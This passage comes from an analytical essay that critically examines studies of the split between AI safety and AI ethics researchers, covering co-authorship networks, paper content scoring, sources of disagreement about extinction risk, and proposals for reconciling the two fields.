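In the real network, Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 73.5 percent for safety authors, 68.2 percent for ethics authors and 83.1 percent overall. (The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the groups counts against each group separately but only once in the total.) They don't explain what they did with the mixed authors, but their own numbers give a strong hint. For every link between the groups, 73.5 percent implies 0.735/0.265, or 2.77, links within safety, and 68.2 percent implies 2.14 within ethics. If there are only two groups, overall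 homophily must be:

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

This matches the published figure. The same sum also gives, to within rounding, the overall figures they report after removing the best-connected authors. The numbers would be very unlikely to match this closely if the network contained a third group.

Roytburg and Miller apparently either left out the mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1 percent figure covers fewer than half of the regular authors and omits the people most likely to have worked with both communities. If they assigned them to sides, the figure covers everyone but treats people who write about both subjects as specialists in one. They describe the in-group links as joining authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which would be true only if they left the mixed authors out.

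There is still a gap, since only about 51 percent of the links in this two-group network would have fallen within a group if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. But cardiologists also write papers mostly with other cardiologists, so this pattern alone doesn't show a schism. To show that safety and ethics are unusually far apart, we would need the share of within-group links for two other neighbouring specialities in AI, which the study doesn't provide.

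### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the figure in their results is for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes from safety researchers to ethics researchers, where each step is a shared paper. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people.

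The study's own control test undermines this. The test kept the network unchanged but assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, and the top 5 percent of authors still lay on 86.4 percent of the routes. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people co-writing papers with a great many others, and very little of it has to do with safety and ethics.

The distances are also smaller than the word "schism" suggests. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random, so the two groups are further apart than chance would predict. But only 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, so an ethics researcher is, on average, slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

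### Silence, and a little hostility

Co-authorship doesn't capture cases where people read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) instead examined the content of 3,555 papers. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest came from an earlier review of safety research and from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. A language model scored how directly each paper dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

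It classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. The other 163 were divided like this:

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects its way of framing the problem | 26 | 6 |
| Sets its concerns alongside its own without examining them | 24 | 48 |
| Works on a problem that the fields share | 21 | 38 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on stopping an image classifier from failing on blurry photographs would count as disengaged, even though someone working on that problem has no particular reason to discuss predictive policing.

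The check on the model's scores is also weaker than it looks, because the two researchers changed some of their own scores after reading the model's reasons. Their agreement with the model then rose from 0.48 to 0.68 for one score and from 0.38 to 0.62 for the other, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Their results suggest that the charges of determinism and myth don't always keep the fields apart. Among the 163 papers that weren't disengaged, 26 critically examine concepts and narratives about AI, which is the kind of criticism those charges belong to. Nine of these reject the other field's framing, but 14 work on problems the two fields share.

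The dispute also predates the public letters of 2023. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reconcile "presentist" and "futurist" factions by suggesting that people who care about AI's effects on society join forces against those who build it mainly for intellectual reasons.

Differences in method may explain much of the gap. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less and collaborated across disciplines less often. A researcher who proves theorems about software agents and one who interviews warehouse workers may never write a paper together, even if they agree about extinction risk. Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through a conference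 meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the participants were probably more open to collaboration than most researchers.

The charges could still be a cause of the gap. A young researcher who has heard that safety people belong to a doomsday cult may well look for co-authors elsewhere, and publication databases don't include collaborations that never happened. Roytburg and Miller could test part of this with the data they have. If the public disputes pushed people apart, homophily should have risen in papers published after 2023. They could also compare safety researchers with ethics researchers who use similar mathematics. If the gap nearly vanished, method would be the better explanation, and if it remained wide, beliefs and loyalties would look more important.

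Even then, a keyword is a poor guide to what someone believes about AGI. The safety list includes "interpretability", "testing" and "validation", so many of the "safety" authors may never have written about superintelligence, and the critics' charges don't apply to those who haven't.

### Facts, forecasts and values

Counting papers shows that researchers keep apart, but not what they disagree about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. They had language models break each guest's reasoning about AI into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models then compared optimists' and pessimists' arguments about extinction, including those of people who had never met.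 For each pair, they looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two people settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy hold typical opposing views. LeCun thinks that AI will improve gradually and defences will improve with it, as spam filters did with spam. Yampolskiy thinks that we can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Both want humanity to survive, and they mostly agree about what AI can do today.

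Evidence can help resolve some of these disputes. The charge that AGI risk narratives treat intelligence as magic is about what intelligence can and can't cause, and research can narrow that disagreement. The charge of determinism is partly about forecasts, which time will settle, though perhaps too late. The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy doesn't depend on whether these narratives resemble the Book of Revelation.

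But the divide between optimists and pessimists isn't the same as the one between ethics and safety researchers. Many ethics researchers are pessimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, and part of their complaint is about which problems deserve attention first, which is largely a question of values. Bristow and colleagues count this among the real differences between the camps. They think safety research mostly expresses a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics research gives priority to those who are already most burdened. The podcast study could easily understate this disagreement because it compares people answering the same question.

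The models also had to infer the 42.5 percent of value premises that guests left unstated, on the assumption that each argument was meant to make sense. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests that the extraction was reliable but doesn't test the later step of identifying where two arguments disagree. Koçak and colleagues' findings have some outside support from another project, in which experts with opposing views argued with one another for months and also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

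Some of the disagreement may come from people not knowing the other side's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, a central part of the AGI risk argument. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may see no reason to read about them.

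### Proposals for closing the gap

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) makes the simplest proposal, that each side should take an interest in the other's work for its own reasons. It argues that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these could greatly affect what happens later, and that people working on today's problems could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. This answers the charge of determinism well, because it assumes that present decisions change the future. It also answers the charge of distraction where the same work serves both purposes, but not where the two sides compete for the same funding. It doesn't address the charges of magic and myth.

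*Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, proposes a more modest approach based on the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, both sides endorsed watermarks in 2023. The approach deliberately leaves all of the critics' charges unanswered. It stops working when the two sides' reasons lead them to different rules, as happened over whether to halt large training runs.

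Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in 2023 that people should evaluate a particular risk separately from the politics of risk. This helps with the charge of myth and with suspicions about who profits, because someone can distrust OpenAI's motives and still ask whether its models are dangerous. It can't settle the charge of magic, which is about the evaluation itself. It also doesn't address much of the distraction claim, because deciding which risk to fund is a political question.

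Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, writing in *Science* the same year, thought that a purely technical programme of safety research was inadequate and that researchers should study AI together with the people and institutions around it. This approach largely answers the charge of determinism, because institutions can decide not to build something. It also addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the charge of magic, which holds that a system gets most of its power from what people connect it to. But it is hard to tell who is doing such research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their comparison because they found it unclear what the term means in practice and how it differs from ordinary safety work.

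The most practical advice comes from Bristow and colleagues, who recommend testing disputed claims, working in broad coalitions, giving the public a say in how AI is governed, and being a "surprising validator", someone who openly admits when the other side is right. They also borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and people's particular conceptions of it. On this view, someone can keep the concept of AI safety while rejecting the transhumanist conception of it, in which AGI has a grand role in human history. This is a fair reply to the charge that AGI risk is a myth and to arguments based on the field's origins.

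The paper treats the charge of determinism as a real difference between the two fields. It observes that ethics researchers believe developers can do a lot about deep social problems, while safety researchers doubt that developers can do much even about technical ones. This is perceptive, though it fits people who think competition leaves everyone little choice better than it fits those who want to ban AGI. The charge of magic also stands, because the paper doesn't try to settle how likely uncontrollable AI is.

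Another way to close the gap is to define safety more broadly. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, and only a few papers discussed extinction directly. They warn that tying safety to extinction drives away researchers who don't share that fear, misleads the public about the field, and gives sceptics a reason to oppose useful safety measures.

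The warning is sensible, but their search was bound to produce a broad field. They looked for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and they left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Their review does weaken the distraction claim, because so much of the work called safety concerns present systems. It also shows that most of these papers don't depend on the AGI risk argument, but it doesn't answer the charges of determinism, magic or myth against the papers that do.

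### Catastrophe from ordinary harms

The most ambitious proposal would merge the two subjects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused suddenly by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society over the years until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, rumours spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, can happen without a collapse.

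This story doesn't require a superintelligent machine, so it avoids most of the charge of magic. It also offers the best answer to the distraction claim, because someone who works on disinformation or surveillance is already working on existential risk. It partly answers the charge of determinism too. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to watch each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system, and this makes sense only if people can interrupt the process. The story is still open to the charge of myth, because its corrupt world, time of trials and final crisis fit Thelot's template at least as well as a paperclip machine does.

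Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest on whether a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh raises the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but it is also an example of recovery. To show that a collapse would be irreversible, Kasirzadeh would need to explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding, and the 2040 scenario ends without doing so.

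### Can one framework override the other?

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch accept that work on present and future risks could in theory inform each other. But they think dialogue fails once longtermists weigh present harms against an enormous number of future lives, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

That is a fair description of strong longtermism, and friendlier conferences won't change it. But it applies to fewer people than Müller and Spielkamp imply, since anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can rank that risk first without counting future generations. They may think 10 percent is absurd, but then the two sides disagree about a probability, which they can discuss.

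Müller and Spielkamp also describe their own path to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can deal with existential threats. They think longtermists neglect such paths because long causal chains are hard to model. This path closely resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, so the two frameworks seem to have room for agreement there.

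This is an uncomfortable position for people who care about rights. If present harms matter because they might contribute to a collapse, then harms that won't contribute to one are ignored. If a biased program rejects a woman's loan application, she has been wronged even if civilisation is secure. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social harms have existential implications, and AlgorithmWatch's objection still applies to those that don't.

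It may be better to give different teams or government departments responsibility for different concerns, as Bristow and colleagues suggest, than to rank every concern with one calculation. Most governments already work this way. An aviation inspector doesn't have to prove that plane crashes are worse than housing discrimination before inspecting a plane. However, somebody still has to divide the money between the departments, and the longtermist's very large number becomes relevant again in that decision.
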